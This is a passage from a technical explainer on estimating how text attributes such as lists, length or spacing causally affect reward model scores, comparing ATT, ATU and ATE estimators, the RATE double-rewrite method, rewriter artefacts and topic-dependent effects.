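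The ATU is a better guide to a blanket change, such as a standing instruction to use lists in every answer, than to reinforcement learning, which can add lists to some responses and remove them from others. For example, a language model that can tell how-to prompts from opinion prompts could add lists to the 10 how-to answers without one and drop them from the 10 opinions that have one. This would raise the mean to 3.0 and leave the number of lists at 50. None of the three averages predicts that outcome, and it would be wrong to infer from the ATU of −0.4 that lists would become rarer.

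The ATE compares the average reward if every response had a list (2.5) with the average if none did (2.0). The language model's current behavior matches neither case. The ATE suits an auditor who wants a description of the reward model over a given set of prompts that doesn't depend on how the language model currently uses lists.

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) states that the ATT is the most useful average for policy when the treated units in the data are representative of all the units anyone is ever likely to treat. For lists, this condition would hold if the language model kept using them in the same kinds of answers as before. Training against the reward model can easily break the condition, because it may change where the language model uses lists.

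According to *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), the choice between the ATT and the ATE will probably depend on both substantive reasons and the available data. An auditor with a rewriter has more freedom to choose than a medical researcher, who cannot undo a treatment that a patient has already had. The rewriter can remove lists as easily as it can add them, so the available data limit the choice only when one of the two groups is very small.

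Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models might be asymmetric in the way that people are, and cite prospect theory, in which a loss weighs more than an equal gain. The comparison seems misleading for a reward model that scores one response at a time, because such a model has no reference point from which to count gains and losses. For an ideal pair, the difference R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) is the same whether the auditor started from the response with the list or the one without it. The ATT and the ATU can differ only because they cover different responses. However, the verdict of a judge that reads both responses together could depend on which one it uses as the reference.

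### The three RATE estimators

All these definitions use ideal pairs, which nobody has. Reber and colleagues propose RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which uses rewritten text for both members of each pair. Its inputs are a reward model, a rewriter, and a dataset of prompts and responses, with each response labeled for whether it has the attribute. It first counts the responses with the attribute, n₁, and those without it, n₀.

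For each response that has the attribute, the rewriter removes it and then, working from its own rewrite, puts it back. The ATT estimate is the mean difference between the scores of those two texts:

ATT estimate = (1/n₁) Σ [R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(x, y, 0))], summed over responses with W = 1.

For each response that lacks the attribute, the rewriter adds it and then takes it away again:

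ATU estimate = (1/n₀) Σ [R(x, Re(x, y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(x, y, 1), 0))], summed over responses with W = 0.

The last line of the procedure combines them in proportion to the size of the two groups:

ATE estimate = n₁/(n₀ + n₁) × ATT estimate + n₀/(n₀ + n₁) × ATU estimate.

None of these formulas uses the original response's score. The original only supplies the content and determines which group the response belongs to. If the auditor compared the original with a single rewrite, the result would include the effects of any other changes the rewriter made, such as correcting typos. Comparing two rewrites is meant to cancel those effects.

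Two answers from the online forum ELI5 illustrate the calculation, with length as the attribute and ArmoRM as the reward model. A short answer about solid-state drives scored 0.1735 after the rewriter lengthened it and 0.1633 after the rewriter shortened it again, so it adds about 0.010 to the ATU sum. A long answer about dropping a nuclear bomb on a hurricane scored 0.1343 after the rewriter shortened it and 0.1397 after the rewriter lengthened it again, so it adds about 0.005 to the ATT sum.

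Reber and colleagues prove that the method works under two assumptions. Both use their division of a response into W, Z (what the rewriter never changes) and ξ (what it may change). One assumption is that ξ contributes to the score separately from everything else:

R(X, Y(W, Z, ξ)) = R_WZ(X, W, Z) + R_ξ(X, ξ).

The other is that each rewrite draws a new value of ξ from a distribution that depends only on the rewriter. Rewriter artefacts then have the same distribution whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and regardless of the original response.

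The proof is short. Take a response with the attribute, and write ξ₁ and ξ₂ for the values of ξ after one rewrite and after two. The expected difference between the two scores is

(R_WZ(x, 1, z) + E[R_ξ(x, ξ₂)]) − (R_WZ(x, 0, z) + E[R_ξ(x, ξ₁)]).

Because ξ₁ and ξ₂ have the same distribution, their expected contributions cancel and leave R_WZ(x, 1, z) − R_WZ(x, 0, z). In the ideal pair, both texts share one value of ξ, so its contribution also cancels and leaves the same expression. Averaging over the responses with W = 1 gives the ATT. The same steps for the responses with W = 0 give the ATU, and the weighted sum of the ATT and ATU gives the ATE.

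The theorem therefore guarantees that the three estimators are unbiased, meaning correct on average at any sample size, and consistent, meaning that they approach the true values as the dataset grows. It does not show that any one pair is a good counterfactual, or that a particular rewriter satisfies the assumptions. The proof also requires less than the stated assumptions, because only the average contribution to the score has to match. For example, if a rewriter uses more commas when it lengthens a text than when it shortens one, the estimates are still correct as long as commas don't affect the reward model's scores.

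### Where the assumptions can fail

Suppose that the rewriter in the list example puts headings in bold whenever it writes a list and never when it writes prose, and that bold headings add 0.4 points to the reward. RATE's second rewrite cannot cancel this artefact because it always comes with the attribute, so every comparison is between a list with bold headings and prose without them. This raises each estimate by 0.4 points, to 1.8 for the ATT, 0 for the ATU and 0.9 for the ATE, and the finding that lists would hurt the responses without them disappears.

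Artefacts could also build up with each pass. If every rewrite adds 0.1 points of polish, text rewritten twice has a 0.1-point advantage over text rewritten once. The twice-rewritten text has the list in the ATT comparison and lacks it in the ATU comparison, so the ATT estimate rises to 1.5 and the ATU estimate falls to −0.5. The ATE estimate stays at 0.5 because the two groups are equally large and the errors cancel. An auditor might therefore report a gap of 2.0 between the ATT and the ATU when the real gap is 1.8.

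The additive form allows the attribute to interact with anything in Z, but not with ξ. Lists can help how-to answers and hurt opinions, because the user's question is part of Z, which the rewriter doesn't change. But suppose a list adds three points to the score of a carelessly written how-to answer and two points to the score of a polished one. RATE polishes both versions before comparing them, so it estimates an effect of two points even if every original was careless. That estimate is correct for text in the rewriter's style. It is probably good enough when the originals come from a similar language model, but less so for forum posts like those on ELI5.

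A more basic failure occurs when removing the attribute destroys content. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a summary of treatment options for anxiety scored 0.164. When told to make it less helpful, the rewriter reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When told to make that version more helpful, the rewriter asked for more detail about what the user needed to know about pills, which scored 0.040. The RATE estimate for helpfulness is the difference between the two rewrites, −0.007, even though the original scored more than three times as much as the unhelpful version.

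The treatment options should have been part of Z, but the rewriter deleted them and could not recover them. Reber and colleagues did not show the rewriter the prompt, which they acknowledge could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness. The rewriter could at least have written another useful answer if it had seen the prompt, though not necessarily with the same content. This problem affects lists much less, because a paragraph can keep all the items and the rewriter can separate them again.

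The rewriter sometimes returns a text unchanged. This apparently happened with a passage about Jesus and a woman at a well, where the original, the supposedly less helpful rewrite and the restored version all scored 0.15391. Such pairs add zeros to the sum and pull the estimated effect towards zero. Reber and colleagues note that language models with safety training tend to avoid making a text less helpful, and they advise checking the rewrites for this. Since RATE needs a rewrite that lowers helpfulness for every response, these refusals can shrink both the ATT and the ATU.

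### The size of the gaps in practice

Reber and colleagues report that, for length on ELI5, the ATT and the ATU can differ substantially from each other and from the ATE. The paper also prints randomly sampled responses and their rewrites, with their scores. The following table applies the estimators by hand to three of these samples for ArmoRM.

| Responses and attribute | With the attribute | Without it | ATT estimate | ATU estimate | ATE estimate |
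|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 answers, length | 4 | 4 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Chatbot replies, positive sentiment | 4 | 6 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Film reviews, positive sentiment | 5 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Samples of eight or ten responses are too small to establish the size of any gap, but they show how one can arise. Among the chatbot replies, the ATT estimate is about twice the ATU estimate. The rewriter reversed the meaning of the reply about a criminal justice degree, and that reply accounts for more than half of the ATT sum. Without it, the ATT estimate falls to 0.016, close to the ATU estimate of 0.014. So before concluding that a reward model treats two groups of responses differently, an auditor should check whether the rewriter treated them differently.

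Reber and colleagues repeated their resampling test on a larger scale, with 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for helpfulness and complexity. They changed the mix in steps until every helpful response was complex and every unhelpful one was simple. The RATE estimate of the ATE for ArmoRM stayed stable, as it should, while the naive difference shifted. Half of the responses were helpful and half were complex at every stage, so the ATE should stay the same even if the effect of one attribute depends on the other. The stability of the ATT and the ATU would not be a fair test of the method, because the resampling changed which responses had the attribute and both could legitimately have moved.

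The clearest evidence that the ATT and ATU really differ comes from a study in which the attribute belongs to the prompt. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and scored responses with a Skywork reward model. The same response got a higher score under the white and the male versions of a prompt, and the advantage was larger for responses that a language model had written for those versions. The ATT therefore exceeds the ATU if a white or male prompt counts as the treatment.

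The average advantage could be an arbitrary offset between the two versions of the prompt, but the gap between the groups of responses cannot, because an offset is the same for both groups and cancels when they are compared. Demir and colleagues point out that GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, standardises scores within each prompt, which removes a uniform shift but not a preference for some responses over others. The part of the effect that remains in training is therefore the difference between the ATT and the ATU, which a single average over all responses would hide.

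### Choices built into an audit's design

In *A tutorial comparing different covariate balancing methods* (2020), written for researchers who evaluate treatment programmes, the first step is to choose between these averages. Auditors of reward models often make this choice implicitly when they decide, for other reasons, which responses to rewrite.

Wang and colleagues define a counterfactual pair as two rewrites of a sampled response, one with the attribute and one without it. To save money, they used the sampled response as the version without the attribute. They justified this by using a language model to measure how often the sampled responses already had each of the 17 attributes in their final list. The share ranged from zero to 33.1%, and for 11 attributes it was 6% or less. They also measured the share of responses that had the attribute after rewriting. The table gives seven of the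 17 attributes, with the difference between the two shares.

| Attribute | Present before rewriting (%) | Present after rewriting (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Triple spaces between words | 0.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.6 | 98.4 | 96.8 |
| Claims to keep learning from interactions | 10.2 | 98.0 | 87.8 |
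| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | 14.8 | 96.0 | 81.2 |
| Long bullets instead of short, punchy lines | 29.7 | 77.3 | 47.6 |
| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 33.1 | 99.9 | 66.8 |

The shortcut determines the estimand for triple spaces, but this is harmless because none of the sampled responses had them. P(W = 1) is therefore zero, so there is no group over which to calculate an ATT, and the ATE equals the ATU. The only way to estimate this effect is to add triple spaces to ordinary responses.

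The shortcut causes more error in the bottom rows. About a third of the responses already praised vigilance, so both texts in those pairs had the attribute. Those pairs contribute little to the score change and dilute the average. For long bullets, more than a fifth of the rewrites did not have the attribute, which reduces the average further. If the attribute had the same effect on every response and the rewriter changed nothing else, the measured score change would be 0.476 times the true effect for long bullets and 0.992 times for triple spaces. Two biases with the same measured strength could therefore differ in true strength by a factor of two.

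In the running example, suppose an audit adds a list to each of the 100 responses that doesn't already have one, then compares all 100 results with their originals. The 50 responses that already had a list don't change, which dilutes the average. The scores of the other 50 change by −0.4 on average, so the audit reports −0.2. This is the difference between the rows for "in every response" and "as they do now" in the earlier table of mean scores. It is a meaningful quantity, but it equals the ATU multiplied by the share of responses without a list, so anyone who reads it as the ATU will underestimate the effect by half. The auditor could fix this with little extra work by running the classifier on the originals and dropping those that already have the attribute.

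The study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also amplifies a feature in a base response and compares the result with the base response, so it comes closest to an ATU. Such an audit can't show how much a feature changes the scores of existing responses that already have it. In the list example, it would miss the 1.4 points.

Other designs select responses by their scores. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a rewriting prompt adapted from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. The rewriter receives two responses with their scores, along with an attribute that may explain why one scored higher, and must write a version of the lower-scoring response that is better on that attribute. This is a sensible way to look for what drives a preference, but the average score change would not be an ATU. In the list example, if only one of two responses to the same prompt has a list, the response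 without it scores lower only when the prompt is a how-to prompt. Adding lists to these lower-scoring responses would therefore raise the score by two points every time, even though the ATU is −0.4.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the influence of an attribute, such as length, on a reward model's score by finding the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to that attribute. For length, it uses both lengthening and shortening rewrites. A separate term in the training objective captures changes that all the rewrites share, so that the method does not attribute the rewriter's general habits to length. An audit that only lengthened responses would have trouble separating length from the rewriter's style, because the two would always occur together.

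Even with rewrites in both directions, the auditor still has to choose how to weight the two groups. Suppose that only 5% of a language model's responses contain a list, and that the auditor draws 500 responses with a list and 500 without to get precise estimates for both groups. If the ATT is 1.4 and the ATU is −0.4, as before, RATE's formula weights the groups by their sizes in the sample and gives an ATE of 0.5. To get the ATE over the responses the language model actually produces, the auditor should use weights of 0.05 and 0.95, which give −0.31.

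## Why adding an attribute and removing it give different answers

An auditor can use the correct weights to combine the two groups, but not to explain why they differ. When an audit rewrites in both directions, the average from adding the attribute seldom matches the average from removing it. For most reward models, the mismatch can't be because the model penalizes losing a list more than it rewards gaining one.

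### One pair has one difference

A pointwise scorer is a reward model that scores each response alone, so the difference between two texts' scores doesn't depend on which text was the original. The analogy Reber and colleagues draw from prospect theory to human preferences therefore fails. If adding and removing an attribute give different numbers, the auditor must have scored different pairs of texts.

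If a user pastes in a draft and asks for a revision, the draft is part of the prompt, so exchanging the draft and the revision changes the prompt as well as the response.

A pointwise scorer can still lower scores more for adverse cues than it raises them for favourable ones. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models rate answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, then attached cues unrelated to quality, such as an attribution to GPT-4 (favourable) or GPT-2 (adverse). Favourable cues raised the mean score by 0.02 to 0.24, depending on the judge, while adverse cues lowered it by 0.36 to 0.94. Xu and colleagues compare this to negativity bias in people. The asymmetry comes from comparing three texts: the plain answer, the one with the favourable cue and the one with the adverse cue. Deleting "GPT-2:" from the adverse version would raise the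 score by exactly as much as inserting it had lowered it. The asymmetry therefore depends on where the plain answer's score falls between the other two, not on whether a cue is added or removed.

The results for one cue suggest a different explanation for some of the unevenness. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 on average. A note that 92% found it helpful also lowered the score, by about 0.46. The favourable range above leaves out the two types of cue that backfired like this. Perhaps any note about reviewers lowers the score by about one point, and the reviewers' verdict then adds or subtracts 0.55. If so, the judge would respond equally strongly to good and bad verdicts. A neutral note, saying only that reviewers had read the answer, would help to separate the two explanations.

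Pairwise judges read both responses together, so the order can matter. Suppose a judge favors the version with the attribute by d, but also gives a bonus p to whichever response comes first. If the auditor always puts the original first, removing the attribute gives an estimate of d + p and adding it gives d − p. With d = 1 and p = 0.3, the estimates are 1.3 and 0.7, even if both cases compare the same two texts. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results recovers d.

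In *VoirDire*, a method for combining the verdicts of several judges, Shin and Sala (2026) test for position preference by swapping the order of two candidates without changing their text. They don't subtract the average shift from their measurements, because a consistent shift may be the preference they want to detect. Reber and colleagues remark that their results extend easily to reward functions that compare two responses, but this is true only if order has no effect or the auditor balances it.

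### Different starting responses and unequal edits

With a pointwise scorer, adding an attribute and removing it can give different answers for three reasons. The starting responses may differ, the two edits may not be inverses of each other, or the rewriter may change something besides the attribute.

The ATT and the ATU should differ only because their starting responses differ, but an audit's design can exaggerate the influence of those responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. It checks each explanation by adding the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In one test, on the reward model FsfairX, adding the behaviour raised the score as predicted in 65.3% of cases, removing it lowered the score in 58.6%, and both edits succeeded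 in 48.4%. So about 17% of the explanations passed only the addition test, and about 10% passed only the removal test.

These rates can't show whether direction itself matters, because additions and removals are always made to different kinds of response. In one example, a user asks whether a MacBook has three legs or four. The lower-scoring response said four, and the higher-scoring one explained that a laptop has no legs. Adding a clarification to the wrong answer raised its score by 5.562, but removing the clarification from the right answer lowered its score by only 0.328. The addition probably corrected the mistake, whereas the other response could still be right without its clarification.

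Choosing responses by score can also make an explanation appear correct when the behaviour has no effect, because any rewrite might repair faults in a low-scoring response or damage the strengths of a high-scoring one. He and colleagues also made untargeted edits to some responses, to compare the quality of rewriting methods. Score changes from such edits would show how much of the success rate comes from rewriting alone.

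Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, create training data the same way, by degrading good answers and upgrading bad ones. They acknowledge that other attributes may change too. Unequal edits do limited harm in training, which requires knowing only which version is better. They would be a bigger problem for an auditor who reused such pairs to compare the size of the effect in each direction. In one example, an upgrade for accuracy added an explanation of how darker surfaces absorb more radiation to an answer about global warming. A degradation for accuracy could be a different kind of edit, inserting a false statement instead of deleting an explanation.

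The problem is clearest with length, because lengthening a text means inventing content and shortening it means deleting some. Reber and colleagues give a full example from the forum ELI5, an answer about why it feels good to shake your limbs after stretching. The original has about 71 words, and the reward model ArmoRM scored it 0.113. The rewriter expanded it to 117 words, mostly by repeating itself, and the score rose to 0.127. It then cut the expanded version to 56 words, and the score rose to 0.138. ArmoRM therefore appears to reward length in the first rewrite and penalise it in the second. But the rewriter removed 61 words after adding 46, and the final version is tighter than the original.

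The edits can also differ in size when the target attribute isn't length. In another example, a chatbot's reply already called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, although the dataset labelled it as lacking positive sentiment. Making it positive changed "great" to "wonderful" and raised the score by 0.002. Reversing the sentiment then changed "wonderful" to "disappointing" and lowered the score by 0.052. The first edit hardly changed the sentiment, but the second made the reply much more negative than the original. This reply accounts for more than 60% of the ATU sum for the ten chatbot replies discussed earlier, so that estimate depends largely on a mislabelled response.

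He and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a user asks why cattle can fly. One response contradicted itself about whether cattle have wings. To make it answer directly, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the top, which raised the score by 2.73. The other response already began with a direct answer. To remove that behaviour, the rewriter moved the answer to the end of the explanation, which lowered the score by 1.31. Only the first edit changed whether the response contained a clear answer.

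Rewriters also seem to find removal harder. He and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to grade rewrites of 50 response pairs from 1 to 10, with high marks for minimal edits that changed only the intended behaviour. Plain rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added a behaviour and 7.97 when they removed one. GPT-5-mini was grading its own rewrites, but GPT-4.1-mini's grades were also higher for additions (9.44) than for removals (8.43). When He and colleagues dropped explanations that didn't fit the pair and showed the rewriter which phrases to edit, GPT-5-mini's average grades rose to 9.60 for additions and 9.32 for removals. RATE assumes that a rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the gap between plain additions and removals is a reason for caution.

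### How an artefact biases a single rewrite

Suppose that every rewrite adds a constant bonus b to the score, perhaps by correcting typos, and that the auditor compares each original with a single rewrite. For responses that start with the attribute, this is the rewrite error described earlier, and it lowers the estimate:

ATT estimate = ATT − b.

When the rewriter adds the attribute, the bonus goes to the version with it:

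ATU estimate = E[R(X, Re(X, Y, 1)) − R(X, Y) | W = 0] = ATU + b.

The ATE estimate is the weighted sum of the two:

ATE estimate = P(W = 1) × (ATT − b) + P(W = 0) × (ATU + b) = ATE + b[P(W = 0) − P(W = 1)].

Here are the results for the running example with b = 0.6 and for the version in which only 5% of responses contain a list.

| Estimand | True value | Single-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ATT | 1.4 | 0.8 |
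| ATU | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| ATE, lists in 50% of responses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ATE, lists in 5% of responses | −0.31 | 0.23 |

The ATU estimate has the wrong sign, so the auditor would recommend adding lists to responses that lists would make worse. When the two groups are equally large, the errors in the ATT and ATU estimates cancel and the ATE estimate is correct, which makes it a poor check on the rewriter. When few responses have lists, the ATE estimate also has the wrong sign.

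The bonus can also make the effects of adding and removing a list look different when they are equal. If a list added exactly one point to every response, the estimates from the same rewriter would be 1.6 for adding lists and 0.4 for removing them. An auditor could easily conclude from this that adding a list raises the reward much more than removing one lowers it.

The bonus may differ between the groups. If it is b₁ for responses with the attribute and b₀ for responses without it, the bias in the ATE estimate is P(W = 0) × b₀ − P(W = 1) × b₁. When b₀ and b₁ differ, equal group sizes no longer make this bias zero. Reber and colleagues used this fact to test their method.

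### Typos in reviews that start with a vowel

Reber and colleagues took film reviews from IMDB and treated "starts with a vowel" as the attribute. They inserted typos only into the reviews that started with a vowel. They scored all the reviews with the reward model FsfairX, using a simple request for a movie review as the prompt. There is no obvious reason for a review's first letter to affect its reward, so the true effect should be close to zero. However, typos lower the score, and the rewriter, GPT-4o, corrects them even without instructions to do so.

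In one example, a review with typos in 30% of its words began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. The rewriter removed the initial vowel by starting with "Great" instead, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The second rewrite restored "It" at the start but not the typos, so the score stayed at −5.6.

The single-rewrite comparison gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, an apparent penalty for starting with a vowel. The double-rewrite comparison gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

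A review that began "My girlfriend" had no typos to correct. The rewriter changed the opening to "An ex-girlfriend", and the score stayed at −5.2. The second rewrite changed it to "My ex-girlfriend" rather than back to "My girlfriend", and the score was −5.1. In these two examples, b₁ is about 2 and b₀ is about 0. If these examples were typical and half of the reviews started with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate of the ATE would be one point too low.

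The full experiment followed this pattern. As Reber and colleagues increased the share of words with typos, the naive difference and the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that a second rewrite can remove an artefact of this kind. It is weaker evidence that RATE measures real effects accurately, because a rewriter that fails to change the attribute also produces an estimate of zero. Of the ten reviews that Reber and colleagues print from this experiment, three originally started with a vowel, and two of those still did after the rewrite that was meant to remove it: "Up until" became "Until", and "In the tilte" became "In the title". These failures don't make the estimate wrong here, because the correct answer is zero.

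Artefacts also appeared in the earlier test with a sentiment classifier, where nobody had planted them. The single-rewrite estimate for length became increasingly negative as the long reviews became mostly positive and the short ones mostly negative, but RATE's estimate did not drift. Half of the reviews were long at every stage, so a constant bonus from rewriting would have cancelled out. The drift therefore suggests that the rewriter's side effects differed between positive and negative reviews.

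### The round-trip residue

A double rewrite gives the auditor three scores for each response, and the third makes it possible to see where a gap between adding and removing comes from. Let y₀ be an original that lacks the attribute, y₁ the version after the rewriter adds it, and y₂ the version after the rewriter takes it away again. Leaving out the prompt,

gain on adding = R(y₁) − R(y₀)

loss on removing = R(y₁) − R(y₂)

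gain − loss = R(y₂) − R(y₀).

The last difference, the round-trip residue, compares two texts that should both lack the attribute. If the rewriter works as intended, the gap between gain and loss therefore does not measure how the reward model treats the attribute.

The answer about solid-state drives, one of the ELI5 examples used earlier, scored 0.13385 originally, 0.17354 after the rewriter lengthened it, and 0.16327 after the rewriter shortened it again. Adding length raised the score by 0.0397, and removing it lowered the score by 0.0103. The difference, 0.0294, is the residue left after both rewrites (0.16327 − 0.13385). Almost three quarters of the apparent gain from length therefore remained after the rewrite that was supposed to make the text short again.

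Adding and removing the attribute seem to give different answers because the shortened version kept some of the explanation that the rewriter had invented, including a remark that small drives suit compact devices. The second edit may therefore have removed only part of what the first had added, so 0.0103 isn't necessarily the right answer either. In the example about stretching, the two directions gave opposite signs because the residue of 0.0244 was larger than the gain of 0.0134.

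For a response that starts with the attribute, the residue is the score after the rewriter has removed and restored the attribute, minus the original score. With r₀ for the mean residue among responses that began without the attribute and r₁ for the mean among those that began with it, the estimates are related as follows:

single-rewrite ATU = double-rewrite ATU + r₀

single-rewrite ATT = double-rewrite ATT − r₁.

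Subtracting the second equation from the first splits the asymmetry into two parts, r₀ + r₁ and the difference between the double-rewrite estimates. The table shows this split for the eight ELI5 answers that Reber and colleagues print with their ArmoRM scores.

| Starting answers | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate | Mean residue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers (ATU) | 0.0291 | 0.0041 | 0.0250 |
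| Four long answers (ATT) | 0.0085 | 0.0000 | −0.0085 |

With single rewrites, adding length appears to matter over three times as much as removing it, a gap of 0.0206. The residues account for 0.0165 of that gap, or 80%. All four short answers ended with higher scores than they started with. Some were careless forum posts, and the rewriter corrected a typo in one of them ("keep them form heating"). Of the four long answers, two ended with higher scores and two with lower ones. A constant bonus would have produced the same positive residue in both groups, so this rewriter's side effects seem to depend on the starting text, though eight answers are too few to show how.

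### Finding the source of a gap

An auditor who finds a gap between the two directions should first check that the content matches. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of disagreement between judges, includes a check of this kind. The study took 24 texts that two Gemma judges had scored very differently and had an editor model shorten them, with instructions to keep every technical claim and number. The median text kept all its numbers. Shortening changed the gap between the judges by only 0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.21. The check makes it reasonable to treat this as a result about length, although it would have missed a lost claim that contained no number.

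The additions and removals should also be similar in size. The target in that experiment was 60% of the original length, but the median result was 69%, so an auditor should measure the change instead of trusting the instruction. For length, the auditor can compare pairs in which the rewriter added and removed similar numbers of words. For lists, the auditor can match the number of items. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits benchmarks with rewritten questions, also recommends checking that two rewrites of one question have comparable depth.

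Next, the auditor should calculate the mean residue separately for responses that started with and without the attribute, and read the texts with the largest residues, because the number alone can't distinguish corrected typos from invented content. A control rewrite, which rephrases a response but leaves the attribute alone, helps with the typos because any change in score estimates the bonus directly. In the running example, the control would raise scores by 0.6. Subtracting that from the estimate for adding lists, and adding it to the estimate for removing them, would recover −0.4 and 1.4. Liu and colleagues subtract matched control rewrites for verbosity and emoji, though they apply the correction to the reward model's internal representation. One weakness of this method is that a rewriter may edit more lightly when it doesn't have to change the attribute.

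Scoring the same rewrites with several reward models can help locate bad ones. *CleanScore* looks for questions that at least two models answered correctly in the original form but incorrectly in both rewrites, which would suggest that the rewriting made them harder. On the science benchmark ARC it found three, when about 0.7 would be expected by chance. A reward model audit could similarly look for residues that are large under several models. But Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model, agreement among judges can't be used to tell quality from a shared bias. If every reward model gives higher scores to the rewriter's polish, they will all produce a positive residue even though the content is intact, so the auditor still has to read the text.

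A residue of zero doesn't make a comparison valid. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses edits such as changing "male" to "female" in a description of a patient. A program can reverse this edit exactly, so adding and removing give identical results and the residue is zero. But the swap also changes word frequencies and other features of the text, which may affect the score. The bold headings that the rewriter added to every list in an earlier example would also leave no residue, because they are added and removed along with the list.

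If a gap remains when the edits match in content and size and leave only small residues, the most likely source is the starting responses. The auditor can test this by sorting the starting responses by kind and comparing the effects of adding and removing the attribute within each kind. In the running example, the gap between −0.4 and 1.4 would disappear once the auditor separated how-to answers from opinions.

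## Effects that depend on the prompt and the content

Separating how-to answers from opinions replaces one average with two. A conditional effect is the average effect within one kind of prompt or content. If V records the kind, the conditional effect for kind v is

τ(v) = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)) | V = v].

In the running example, τ is 2 for how-to answers and −1 for opinions. When τ differs between kinds, epidemiologists call the difference effect modification and V an effect modifier.

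The 1.8-point gap between the ATT and the ATU arises entirely because the conditional effects differ and the two groups have different mixes of content. How-to answers make up 80% of the responses with a list and 20% of those without one. If the auditor keeps the conditional effects but gives both groups the same half-and-half mix of content, the average effect is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 for both groups.

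In a real audit, part of the gap may remain after this step. For example, a list might add 2.2 points to the 40 how-to answers that have one, but would add only 1.2 to the 10 that don't, because those 10 describe a single action and have little to itemise. The half-and-half mix would then give 0.6 for one group and 0.1 for the other. This half-point gap would mean that "how-to" is too coarse a category, and that the auditor should also split the answers by number of steps.

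An effect modifier, such as the type of prompt, may not be the reason the effect varies. Lists may raise the scores of how-to answers only because those answers contain several steps. If so, a list would also raise the score of an opinion that gives five separate reasons. An auditor can test this by including opinions with several distinct reasons and how-to answers with one step.

### Lists and triple spaces in one reward model

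Wang and colleagues searched for biases one topic at a time because they expected preferences to differ between topics. They wrote 20 topic descriptions, such as "User asks the assistant to draft a workplace email", and had language models turn each into a set of prompts. Six open models with one billion to 72 billion parameters generated the responses. To measure an attribute's effect, which they call its bias strength, they averaged the score difference over counterfactual pairs and then over the prompts of a topic.

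Three rewriters from different companies made the pairs: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Their instructions were to make minimal edits and keep the approximate length, style and tone. They also had to leave mistakes and even harmful content alone unless the attribute required a change, which should limit artefacts such as corrected typos.

As a check on the method, the effects of seven formatting attributes were measured in Skywork-V2-8B. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of existing datasets, adding a list changed the score by an average of 0.02 (95% margin ±0.14). On 64 prompts asking for a how-to guide, adding a list raised the score by an average of 2.30 (±0.28). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 2.30 means the version with the list is preferred to the version without it about 91% of the time.

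The average effect of 0.02 on the broad prompts could combine positive and negative effects of lists that nearly cancel. For example, if a tenth of these prompts were how-to questions with an effect of 2.30, the rest would have to average about −0.23. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of topic. A language model wrote the how-to prompts, while the broad ones came from instruction and preference datasets, so the two sets could also differ in length, clarity and other ways.

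The effect of triple spaces between words varies even more. Wang and colleagues found this attribute on prompts about political opinions, then measured its effect on all 20 topics with a sample of 240 for each. The table shows the results for ten of the topics.

| Topic | Effect of triple spaces | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming a conspiracy theory | 2.37 | 0.24 |
| The model's own consciousness | 2.31 | 0.22 |
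| Opinions on political events or figures | 1.39 | 0.31 |
| Medical advice | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| How-to guides | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Emotional support | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Interpreting a dream | −0.67 | 0.37 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 | 0.25 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 | 0.37 |
| Drafting a workplace email | −3.68 | 0.43 |

Weighting the 20 topics equally gives an average of 0.07. Reporting only that figure would hide a preference of more than two points in some conversations and a penalty of almost four points in others.

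Wang and colleagues observe that conversational prompts asking for plain text usually, but not always, showed the preference. Scientific explanations are also plain text, yet the effect there is strongly negative. Refusals might explain some of the variation. In the printed examples, two of the three original responses on the conspiracy topic decline to help, and two of the three on the political topic decline to give a view. The reward model may score refusals lower, and the odd spacing may make them harder to detect. If so, the effect should differ between refusals and answers within a single topic, which is easy to check. The effect for Python may have a more ordinary cause, since spaces at the start of a line are part of the language and an edit that is merely ugly in prose could break a program.

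Preferences that vary with the prompt may also come from the training labels. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 sources of labelled response pairs. The preferred response tended to be more verbose than the rejected one in one source, Nectar, and less verbose in another, PPE Best-of-K. These are associations, since nobody rewrote the responses to isolate length. But a reward model learns from such associations, so one trained on a mixture of sources could come to reward length for some prompts and penalise it for others.

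### Averaging over everything else

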